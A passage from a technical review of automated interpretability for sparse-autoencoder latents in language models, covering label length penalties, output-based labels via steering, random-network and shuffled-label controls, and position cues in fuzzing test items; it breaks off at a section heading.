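Suppose a third of the excerpts on which a latent fires mention clothing, a third contain the name Ernest and a third contain tide tables. The explainer detects only the first pattern and outputs the label "items of clothing". If the scorer applies this label perfectly and no non-firing excerpt mentions clothing, it accepts one third of the firing excerpts and rejects the rest, along with every non-firing excerpt. Sensitivity (recall) is then one third, and balanced accuracy is 0.67.

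Adding "or the name Ernest" to the label raises recall to two thirds and balanced accuracy to 0.83. Adding tide tables as well raises both to 1.00. If a label needs a balanced accuracy of 0.75 to pass, the latent counts as unlabeled when its label names one trigger and as labeled when it names two, even though the two-trigger label still misses a third of the activations.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter scores the parts of a label together or separately. If an explainer writes three separate labels and the scorer tests each one alone, each scores 0.67 and the latent stays unlabeled, even though the three labels together describe it completely. In PRISM's test, which uses text written from the label, any one of the three could score 1.

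People can name all three things that activate this latent, but no single name covers them, so "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to whether people can name the latent. The full list predicts when the latent will fire but doesn't explain why the three things belong together.

### Whether length should count against a label

One objection to longer labels is that a long enough label can describe any latent, for instance by listing every exemplar. Testing on new excerpts rules out labels that only list exemplars, but not labels that list words. If someone built a detector for 20 randomly chosen words, a label listing those words would score perfectly on any text. If long lists count as labels, a low unlabeled share no longer shows that the latents correspond to concepts.

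One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each trigger in the label:

adjusted score = balanced accuracy − λ × number of triggers listed

If a latent has n equally common triggers, each one listed adds 1/(2n) to balanced accuracy, so listing them is worthwhile only when 1/(2n) is greater than the penalty λ. With λ = 0.1, a latent with four triggers gets a full list, while one with six gets no label. The penalty therefore rules out long lists, but the experimenter still sets the cutoff by choosing λ, just as they choose the pass mark.

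Counting words or characters instead creates other problems. The label for "54" would lose points for padding, although the latent is simple. A fair penalty would apply to the shortest adequate label, but an explainer can't guarantee that it has found one. Length also depends on vocabulary. "Months" covers twelve words with one because English has a name for the set. This dependence is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can already name, but a coherent concept with no word for it would need a long description and receive the same penalty as an arbitrary list.

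A length penalty can make labels from different explainers easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose whether a latent with three triggers counts as labeled. It would be more informative to report the share of latents that pass with one trigger in the label, with up to three, and with a longer list. This would be fairly easy with the regexes, since Boggust and colleagues already count the elements in each one. Readers could then see how much of the difference between two studies came from the number of triggers allowed in a label.

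## Experiments that intervene on the latent

Some latents activate on text that no short description captures, yet clearly affect what the model generates next. Researchers find that effect by increasing the latent's activation during generation and observing how the output changes. An input label describes the text that activates a latent, and an output label describes the text that the latent makes the model more likely to generate.

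### Easier to name by its effect

Paulo and colleagues found one example in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, a latent that promotes words about reputation. In ordinary text, it fires where such a word is likely to come next. It might fire after "the scandal had ruined the firm's" or "critics have always held her in high". These phrases have little in common, so an explainer that looks for a shared pattern in the excerpts may miss the connection. The latent's detection score was only 0.6.

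An explainer has to approximate everything the model computes before that layer to describe such a latent by its triggers, which may be very hard if the model is capable and the task is difficult. The explainer can describe the latent's effect just by noticing that the words it promotes are about reputation.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often triggers and effects coincide in 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used the logit lens, which multiplies each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns Gemma's final activations into token scores, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that are on this list. Its output score is the rise in probability of the top-ranked token from the list, weighted by rank, when the latent is turned up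 after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the "hair" words it promotes.

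A latent can have a low input score and still be easy to label from text. For example, a latent that fired on every "her" and promoted "hair" would score 0 but have an obvious input label. The results therefore show that triggers and effects usually differ, especially in later layers, but they don't show how many latents can be named only by their effects.

### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues score an output label by how much easier it is to guess from text that the model wrote with the latent turned up:

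S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt and z is the label. The model under study continues the prompt once normally, producing the text g, and once with the latent turned up, producing the text i. The scorer assigns a probability p to the label given each text. The E inside the brackets averages over possible continuations, and the E outside them averages over prompts.

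Suppose the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the altered text. The label is 20 times as likely after the altered text, so this prompt contributes log 20, or about 3.0. A label that is equally likely after both texts scores 0. Subtracting the label's log probability after the normal text keeps it from scoring well just because it is a common phrase or fits the prompt.

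Each latent had 40 prompts, ten for the explainer and 30 for scoring. Each prompt was a passage of up to 64 tokens, cut off at the first token on which the latent fired. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, received the tokens whose probability rose most when the latent was turned up at that point, and summarized them in a short phrase such as "numbers". Gemma then generated up to eight new tokens with and without the latent turned up. The scorer, the base version of the same Llama model, received each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and gave the probability that the label came next.

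### Fixing the strength of the intervention

Almost any latent gets an easy output label if someone amplifies it enough. Arad and colleagues describe a latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" and has almost no output score. At moderate strength, it had no clear effect. At high strength, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". An explainer could label that output in one word, and the scorer could easily guess it.

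To make latents comparable, Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention by the change in the model's predictions:

σ = E_x [ D_KL( p_I(· | x) || p(· | x) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the intervention (p_I) and without it (p). It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the intervention moves probability to tokens that were unlikely before. If the intervention makes the model certain of a token, the divergence is about 0.7 (log 2) when that token's original probability was one half, and about 6.9 (log 1,000) when it was 1 in 1,000.

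For each latent, a search adjusted the amount added to its activation until the divergence was within about 10 percent of a target. Latents differ widely in how much their activation must increase to reach the target, so adding the same amount to each would not have worked. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that 2.7 percent of its selected latents in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 46 percent in layer 36, did not respond at any setting in the tested range. An experimenter using one fixed setting could mistake such latents for latents with no nameable effect.

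Fixing the divergence makes the comparison fair, but the experimenter still chooses the target divergence. SAE latents outscored random latents by a wider margin as the intervention got stronger, so a study with a high target would probably find output labels for more latents than one with a low target.

### How many latents the output labels rescue

Paulo and colleagues compared real latents with their own labels against two baselines, an SAE made of 131,072 random directions and the real latents with their labels shuffled. The real latents with their own labels scored higher than both baselines. Their scores rose in later layers, while the random directions remained uninterpretable there. Being close to the output is therefore not enough to give a direction an effect that can be named.

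In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which come from testing input labels on marked tokens. So latents with poor input labels were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects than latents with good ones. The study also reports that many latents that would normally go uninterpreted can be interpreted by their effects, but it doesn't set a minimum score for calling a latent interpretable or report how many qualify.

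That count can't be calculated from the correlation alone. Suppose 250 of 1,000 latents fail on fuzzing, and the two scores are unrelated. If 20 percent of all latents have a good output label, about 50 of the 250 gain a label, and the unlabeled share falls from 25 to 20 percent. If 60 percent have one, about 150 gain a label, and the share falls to 10 percent. A slight negative correlation would slightly increase the number that gain a label in both cases, but it wouldn't show which case is more likely.

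Any rescue would also be uneven across layers. Intervention scores were low throughout the early layers, so they correlated little with fuzzing scores. The correlation was also weak in layer 41, for unclear reasons. The experiment also left out latents that fired on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens in the corpus. In the Gemma SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30 percent of each layer's latents fire no more than 200 times, so the results don't cover a large group of rare latents.

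### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to write output labels with less compute. VocabProj uses the logit lens, which needs no input text, to find the 50 tokens that the latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and gives them to the explainer. TokenChange turns the latent up on 32 short random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. The paper compared both with MaxAct, the usual method, in which the explainer labels a latent from text that strongly activates it. The explainer was GPT-4o mini for all three methods.

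Each label was tested in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study continued prompts such as "I think" with the latent turned up, and did the same for two other latents chosen at random. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The strength of the intervention was also set by KL divergence.

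For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer adds to), MaxAct labels passed the output test 49 percent of the time, VocabProj labels 57 percent and TokenChange labels 55 percent. These rates overstate how well all three methods work, because the judge can pass by guessing. If the judge guesses whenever a label is no help, only about 24 percent of MaxAct labels and 35 percent of VocabProj labels enabled it to identify the right texts.

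MaxAct labels passed the input test about 57 percent of the time. Giving the explainer output evidence along with the activating text raised this to 67 percent. Output evidence can reduce the unlabeled share even when labels only have to pass the input test, perhaps because the promoted tokens help identify what the excerpts have in common.

Output labels can also describe latents that never fire in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these "dead" latents in Gemma 2 2B and used their output labels and the tokens they promote or suppress to write text that might activate them. This worked for 62 percent of the latents from the residual stream but only 9 percent of those from the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that feed into the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Such a prompt proves that the latent can fire,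 but it is weak evidence of what the latent responds to in ordinary writing.

These methods also have limitations. They describe effects in terms of the model's vocabulary, so they may struggle with a latent that tracks position in a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that their labels were sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt and that the output test was fairly noisy.

### A quarter of latents from the weights alone

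Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, used the logit lens, which doesn't require running the model, to look for latents that promote coherent sets of words. They tested 16,000-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 and 32,000-latent SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. A latent counted as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors the model uses to represent tokens), and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24 percent of latents met all three criteria in Gemma 2 2B, 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 23 percent in Llama.

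The first version of the paper, from January 2026, summarizes this as a quarter of latents directly predicting output tokens. That share depends on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one at the median score of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, because the scores had no natural dividing line. At most half of that layer's latents could therefore pass, however coherent their tokens were. If the three criteria had been unrelated, about an eighth would have passed.

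Coherent tokens also don't prove that a latent has an effect. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, 44 percent of latents passed, but when Arad and colleagues turned up latents in the early layers of the same model, they found output scores near zero. Gemma uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, so the logit lens on an early latent can return the words that trigger it. Llama uses separate matrices, and its pass rate rises from near zero in the first layers to over 60 percent in the last. The figure of a quarter is therefore a poor estimate of how many latents have an output role.

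Some of the remaining latents may have a role that neither kind of label describes. A latent can have a precise effect on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses, without promoting any particular words. Liu and Deng identified latents that affect attention, then removed them in a later test and measured the change in the next layer's attention. The typical effect was at least nine times that of removing a comparable latent.

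### Different meanings at the two ends

DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues tested on 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, has an output score that rewards a label for covering promoted tokens and penalizes it for covering suppressed ones:

output score = (promotion covered − suppression covered) / total promotion

Suppose turning up a latent raises the scores of some tokens by 10 points in total. If the label covers 7 of those points but also covers tokens that lost 3 points, it gets (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.5. Unlike the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, this test intervenes in text that already activates the latent, which is closer to how the latent works in practice. But DAFI can adjust the strength of the intervention while it revises the label, instead of keeping the KL divergence fixed, and this could raise its pass rate.

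A language model judged whether the input and output labels had the same meaning for the 215 latents whose labels both passed, and the researchers reviewed its judgments. The meanings matched in 29.3 percent of cases. In 63.7 percent they differed but had a plausible connection. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The remaining 7 percent had no clear connection, as with a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The last two groups make up the 70.7 percent that Liu and colleagues report as having different meanings.

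That percentage excludes the 35 latents for which at least one label failed. Depending on how many of them have the same meaning at both ends, the share with different meanings would be between 61 and 75 percent of the full sample. The sample also covered only five layers, with equal numbers of latents from each.

The criterion for "same meaning" is also strict. If a latent fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "enacted", its input and output meanings count as different, although many readers would call it a latent about legislation. Two researchers who sorted 40 latents into the same three groups agreed on 70 percent of them. In a similar exercise on 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the input and output labels similar in 41 percent of cases and unrelated in 13 percent.

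The 215 latents already had passing input labels, so output labels could have kept at most the other 35 from being left unlabeled. DAFI's main result is therefore that an input label usually leaves out part of what a latent does, even when the label passes.

### Input labels that fail a causal test

A label that predicts when a unit fires may be wrong about what the unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The observational test checks whether the neuron fires on all text that refers to the labeled concept and on no other text. The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron to represent that concept, by changing the neuron and measuring whether the model handles the concept differently. Even the most confident labels did badly on both tests.

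A neuron can respond to a concept without being the part of the model that uses it. If other neurons carry the same information, changing one has little effect. SAE latents should have this problem less often if each one stands for a single concept, but large SAEs can split a concept among several latents, which would bring the problem back. We can't tell from the result for neurons how many latent labels would fail.

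### Whether an output label is enough

Adding an intervention test can lower or raise the unlabeled share, depending on whether a latent has to pass one test or both. The pass rates that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream give a rough idea of the range. The table assumes that results on the two tests are independent, and the last column removes the output labels that the judge would have matched by guessing:

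| A latent counts as labeled if | Unlabeled share | Without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| its MaxAct label passes the input test | 43% | 43% |
| its MaxAct label passes the input test or its VocabProj label passes the output test | 19% | 28% |
| its MaxAct label passes both tests | 72% | 87% |

The true shares would differ if the same latents tended to pass or fail both tests, but the choice between "or" and "and" would still matter more than most changes of explainer or exemplars.

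The case for accepting an output label is strongest when someone already knows that the latent is active. A reader who sees the reputation latent fire can tell which words Gemma is more likely to write next, and someone who wants more of those words knows to turn this latent up. It would therefore be odd to say that people can't name it.

But a reader can't tell from the output label which passages will activate the latent. "Fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next" is a kind of input label, but a scorer would find it hard to apply, as with Pythia's pronoun latent. An output label also describes what happens when the latent is turned up, possibly well beyond its normal range. Paulo and colleagues describe a variant that sets the latent to zero instead. That would better test the latent's normal role, because words about reputation should become less likely where it would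 have fired.

A latent that passes an output test may still not be useful for steering. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B much better when they kept only latents with high output scores. Liu and colleagues found no such gain on Gemma 2 2B, but they also used a different judge and a different rule for setting the steering strength.

A latent with only an output label should therefore count as labeled if the question is whether people can say what it does, and as unlabeled if the question is whether they can predict when it fires. Most published shares of unlabeled latents are based on the second question. A study that tests both kinds of label could report how many latents have an input label only, an output label only, both, or neither.

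## Control tests with random models, shuffled labels and label-blind rules

Guessing scores 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. This can be too low a baseline, though most studies treat a score well above it as evidence for the label. If the test items reveal the answer, a rule that ignores the label can also score far above 0.5. If latents from an untrained network score as well as latents from a trained one, a good score doesn't show that the label describes anything the network learned. Researchers have checked for these problems by randomizing the network or the SAE, swapping the labels, and scoring the items with no label.

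### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of each. For one copy, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third copy used Pythia's published weights from before training began.

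A negative control kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with noise. Each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model received a different input for "cat" each time.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly on fuzzing. In many settings the average AUROC for the random networks was close to that for the trained one, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot these averages but list scores only for a few randomly drawn latents. In layers 0, 4 and 8 of the largest model, the six latents listed per condition averaged 0.92 with trained weights, 0.80 with random weights and trained embeddings, and 0.52 in the noise control. Six latents per condition are too few to tell whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.80 is real. At a pass mark of 0.6, all twelve latents from the trained and random networks would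 count as labeled, and none from the noise control.

The result held across SAE sizes and sparsities, and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. On the model with a billion parameters, even a very small SAE that reconstructed the activations much less accurately got similar label scores.

Random copies of the smallest models, however, scored clearly lower than the trained versions, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear gap. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in language have their own rare word, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare.

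*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 as well. Those latents did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, so stability across training runs may help distinguish trained models from random ones when label scores do not.

### Real patterns in a random network

One latent in layer 8 of the randomized Pythia fires on the word "spectrum". Its label, about the term "spectrum" and its variations, scored 0.83. The obvious objection to the control is that this label is correct, so a scorer should accept it.

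Heap and colleagues make much the same point, and offer a simple model of how such latents could arise. Suppose that the input x to a layer is a mixture of a few directions from a large set:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z, which is mostly zeros, records which ones are present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. If "spectrum" has its own entry in z, it can get its own latent even if the network has learned nothing. In the noise control, "spectrum" has no fixed direction, which explains why its latents score at chance.

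Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, data became easier for an SAE to describe sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network, even when the data was pure noise. Random networks may therefore add some of this structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

Even if the labels are correct, the control weakens the inference from "most latents have good labels" to "people can name most of what this network learned", because some of those latents might have been there before training. To distinguish learned latents from those, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model. It was usually smaller in the random copies, and latents with a wider spread tended to have worse labels. The trained model also had latents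 that responded to many different tokens and still got good scores. Those latents are better evidence that people can name something the network learned than a latent for "spectrum" is.

### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines got an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

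The comparison comes from a single training run, and none of the baselines is fully random. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn which text should activate each latent. In the third version, a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so training can still improve the directions somewhat. Still, the result suggests that label scores are weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the right directions.

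A fully untrained set of directions did much worse in *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction. It compared SAE latents with neurons and random directions in the same layer of a trained language model, and reports the results as pass rates, which convert directly into unlabeled shares:

| Units | Unlabeled, standard test | Unlabeled, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 54% | 75% |
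| Neurons | 75% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 96% |

One random direction in five passed the standard test, so passing it is only modest evidence that the SAE found anything. SAE latents passed it 2.3 times as often as random directions, and passed the harder test about six times as often. A stricter test can therefore better separate SAE latents from random directions, even though it leaves more of both unlabeled.

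### Shuffled labels

A control that needs less compute keeps the network and the SAE but gives each latent a label written for a different latent. If the score stays above chance, the scorer must be using information other than the label.

In the main detection and fuzzing tests so far, scores fall when the labels are shuffled, as they did with random labels in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. Chen ran the shuffled-label control on detection with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. On 50 GPT-2 latents, balanced accuracy averaged 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

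But a test with shuffled labels can miss clues in the excerpts that help a scorer answer correctly without the label. If the label is about cheese and the excerpts are about finance, a scorer will probably answer "no" every time, which earns exactly 0.5 whatever clues the excerpts contain. The same scorer might still use those clues when a label is vague but plausible. An experimenter has to look for rules that score well without any label to find them.

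### An item that gives away its answer

Chen did this for the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. Their excerpts are 17 tokens long and centered on the latent's strongest activation. Suppose that a latent fires on "return" in financial text, and that every word below is one token:

"The trustees were pleased to report an annual **return** of six percent on the fund 's assets"

"Return" is the ninth of the 17 tokens. The pipeline marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the strongest one in the excerpt, which here means only "return". A non-firing excerpt has no activations to guide the marks, so the pipeline places them at random:

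"Two **eggs** and a **cup** of flour are enough for a **small** batch of **plain** pancakes ."

The scorer has to decide whether the marked words fit the label. But a rule that only checks if the ninth token is marked gets both answers right, and it works equally well if the label is "the word return", "types of cheese" or blank.

The random marks have two more flaws. The pipeline resets its random-number generator before marking each excerpt, so all the non-firing excerpts for a latent have marks in the same positions. Non-firing excerpts also get more marks than firing ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, because the pipeline decides how many to add by counting every active token in the firing excerpts, including those that activate too weakly to be marked.

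Across 500 latents, 91 percent of the firing excerpts had their strongest activation on the middle token, which is how the middle-token rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. A rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969, and the language models that had the labels reached 0.838.

Chen also derives a limit on what any rule of this kind can score:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the pattern of marks differs between firing and non-firing excerpts. It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of marks, in which case no rule based on marks can score above 0.5, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both groups. An experimenter could bring TV to 0 by giving each non-firing excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen firing excerpt. Chen proposes this test but has not built it.

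### The same problem in other pipelines

Neuronpedia's newer runs on 12 latents from Gemma 2 2B use longer excerpts that are not centered. On these excerpts, the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but the mark-counting rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

The current version of Delphi also leaves its excerpts uncentered by default, but it always marks the token at one fixed position in its non-firing excerpts. Only 4.3 percent of the firing excerpts have a mark there, so a rule that answers "yes" whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. SAEBench centers its excerpts but uses them for detection, which has no marks, so none of these rules applies.

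Simulation scores have a similar weakness. On Neuronpedia's centered excerpts, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others, without using the labels, gives an average correlation of 0.73. Jev achieved 0.48 using the labels on a smaller set of these excerpts.

OpenAI's published files for its top-and-random test sets list the five strongest excerpts first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere. This crude rule scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 never had access to the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows instead how much of a simulation score can come from telling strong excerpts from weak ones. Chen separates that part from the part that depends on individual tokens:

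r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activations within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the fraction of the variation in true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same fraction for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it would score η. For OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288.

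### Whether the scorers used the cues

A shortcut in the items can inflate a published score only if the scorer uses it, and Chen found no sign that the scorers relied on the middle token. For each of three scorers, the first 50 latents included 11 firing excerpts with an unmarked middle token, which the rule would reject. The scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of these, about as often as they accepted other firing excerpts. They also rejected all five non-firing excerpts with a marked middle token, which the rule would accept. With only 16 such items per scorer, the test could have missed some use of the cue.

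The number of marks is harder to rule out as an influence on the scorers. They did somewhat better on latents where counting marks also worked better, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.3. The count may have influenced them, or latents that fire sharply on one token may be easier for both the scorers and the counting rule.

The strength of the middle-token cue is also somewhat uncertain, because the positions of the rebuilt marks on non-firing excerpts depend on which version of the code was used, and Chen had to infer the version. With random positions, the rule based on this cue scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically clear. The count rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its score of 0.969 is firmer evidence that the items are flawed.

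Chen also did not find that centered excerpts change which latents score best. For 49 latents, Jev's simulation scores on the stored excerpts correlated at 0.73 with its scores on text without the cue, and at 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. But the test is not very sensitive, since on made-up rankings it detected a distortion only when the cue contributed at least 60 percent of the score.

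Scorers trained on items with a position cue may be more likely to rely on that cue instead of the label. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens activate a latent, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without any labels scored 0.438, which is 83 percent of that score. The version trained with labels fell to 0.193 on text without the position cue.

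### Natural text without the position cue

Chen cut 64-token stretches from a public collection of web pages, with the firing token at a random position. Each latent had five stretches where it fired and five random ones. The middle-token rule now scored 0.003, and even a rule using the best fixed position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real label scored higher than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 latents. Most of the score, 0.285, came from predicting the right tokens within a stretch. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These differences are good evidence that the labels contain information about when the latents fire, although the sample is small and comes from one SAE.

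Jev scored 0.478 on the stored excerpts. The drop on the natural stretches can't be attributed to the position cue alone, because those stretches were also longer and included a larger share of non-firing text.

### Labels that are partly wrong

Shuffled labels are entirely wrong, whereas most bad labels are partly right. The sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues test whether a metric scores partly right labels below correct ones. Their example is a unit that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so it has perfect recall (sensitivity), as does "pet". The label "dog" fits only pictures that activate the unit, so it has perfect precision. F1 and a related measure, intersection over union (IoU), give a perfect score only to "pet".

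The full tests are the ones described earlier, which halve or double the set of inputs that a correct label covers. The table gives the share of units for which the score dropped, as it should:

| Metric | Half the inputs removed | Inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random text | 88% | 60% |
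| Correlation, ordinary text | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: ordinary correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The results were nearly identical when the added inputs came from a real broader category instead of a random draw. The usual versions of detection, fuzzing and simulation rely on metrics that failed at least one test.

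For idealized units that fired on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall detected the added inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their two checks as a minimum. A metric that passes both could still give a top score to the "spectrum" latent from a random network.

### How the unlabeled share could be too low

Most of these faults let weak labels pass, which would make the unlabeled share too low. This can happen even when the scorer uses the label. Suppose a label is so vague that half of all words seem to fit it, and the scorer accepts an excerpt only if every marked word fits. The scorer will then reject 75 percent of non-firing excerpts with two marked words and 94 percent of those with four. If the label fits all the firing excerpts, the extra marks alone raise its balanced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.97, which changes the latent from unlabeled to labeled if the passing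 threshold is 0.9.

Reusing the explainer's exemplars in the test has a smaller effect. Chen found that under Delphi's default settings, 10 of the 50 firing excerpts used to test each latent also appear in the explainer's prompt. If a label covers 60 percent of the unseen firing excerpts but all 10 that the explainer saw, the overlap adds 0.04 to its balanced accuracy. That equals the gap in median detection scores between Llama 8B and Llama 70B as explainers.

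If a scorer with a worthless label followed the middle-token cue on only 27 percent of items and guessed on the rest, it would average 0.63. In the results from Paulo and colleagues, a pass mark of 0.63 leaves a quarter of latents unlabeled.

Counting a latent as labeled only if its score beats the best score available without the label doesn't work as a remedy when the test items are flawed. Of the 500 stored runs scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, only 59 beat the middle-token rule, which would put the unlabeled share at 88 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would be 95 percent. Many of those labels may be good, but when a label-blind rule gets a nearly perfect score, even a good label can't score much higher.

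On the natural text, the same standard gives more sensible results, though they depend on the baseline. Jev failed to beat a shuffled label for 3 of the 49 latents, which leaves 6 percent unlabeled. It failed to beat the latent's best fixed position for 11 latents (22 percent), and a prediction based on each stretch's true average activation for 15 (31 percent). The last two baselines are too strict to be a fair pass mark because both use the true activations, which no scorer has.

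Nobody appears to have recalculated a published unlabeled share after removing these cues, so the size of the error is unknown. The random-network results don't show it either, because Heap and colleagues report average scores but not pass rates.

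## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Detection scoring requires excerpts on which the latent does not fire, and a few latents fire so often that such excerpts are hard to find. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Dense latents make up roughly 0.6 percent of one SAE discussed below and under 0.06 percent of others, so they barely affect the unlabeled share. They can still be a large share of the latents active on any given token.

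### Too few non-firing excerpts

If a latent fires on a fraction q of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that a 32-token excerpt contains no firing is (1 − q)³². For a firing rate of 10 percent, this is 3.4 percent, so about 97 percent of excerpts contain a firing. The table applies the formula to 10 million tokens, the size of the corpus that Paulo and colleagues used, which makes 312,500 excerpts:

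| Firing rate | Excerpts with no firing | Expected number in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.9% | 302,700 |
| 1% | 72.5% | 226,600 |
| 10% | 3.4% | 10,700 |
| 20% | 0.08% | 250 |
| 30% | 0.001% | 3 |

Detection commonly uses 100 non-firing excerpts per latent, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A latent that fires on 30 percent of tokens would not have enough of them, and dropping it also removes it from the denominator of the unlabeled share.

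Real latents don't fire independently on each token. Some dense latents fire on long unbroken runs of tokens, which also leaves longer gaps, so non-firing excerpts should be more common than the table shows. But those excerpts may be unusual text. A latent for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs would go 32 tokens without firing only in something like a row of numbers. A scorer given the label "ordinary prose" could perfectly separate those excerpts from the ones where the latent fires, even though the latent fires on only some tokens in every sentence of ordinary prose.

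Fuzzing also runs short of excerpts where the latent doesn't fire, unless the wrong marks are placed in excerpts where it does. Intruder detection needs an excerpt where the latent doesn't fire too. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) takes that excerpt from text that activates other latents.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of a protein model, did not exclude intruders in which the tested latent fired. This happened in 329 of 5,640 trials, mostly with latents that were among the densest in the sample. Leaving out those trials changed the judge's overall accuracy only from 0.343 to 0.340. One latent, however, fired in 22 of its 24 intruders. It failed overall but reached the pass mark on the other two trials, which are too few to show whether it should have passed.

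### Graded signals

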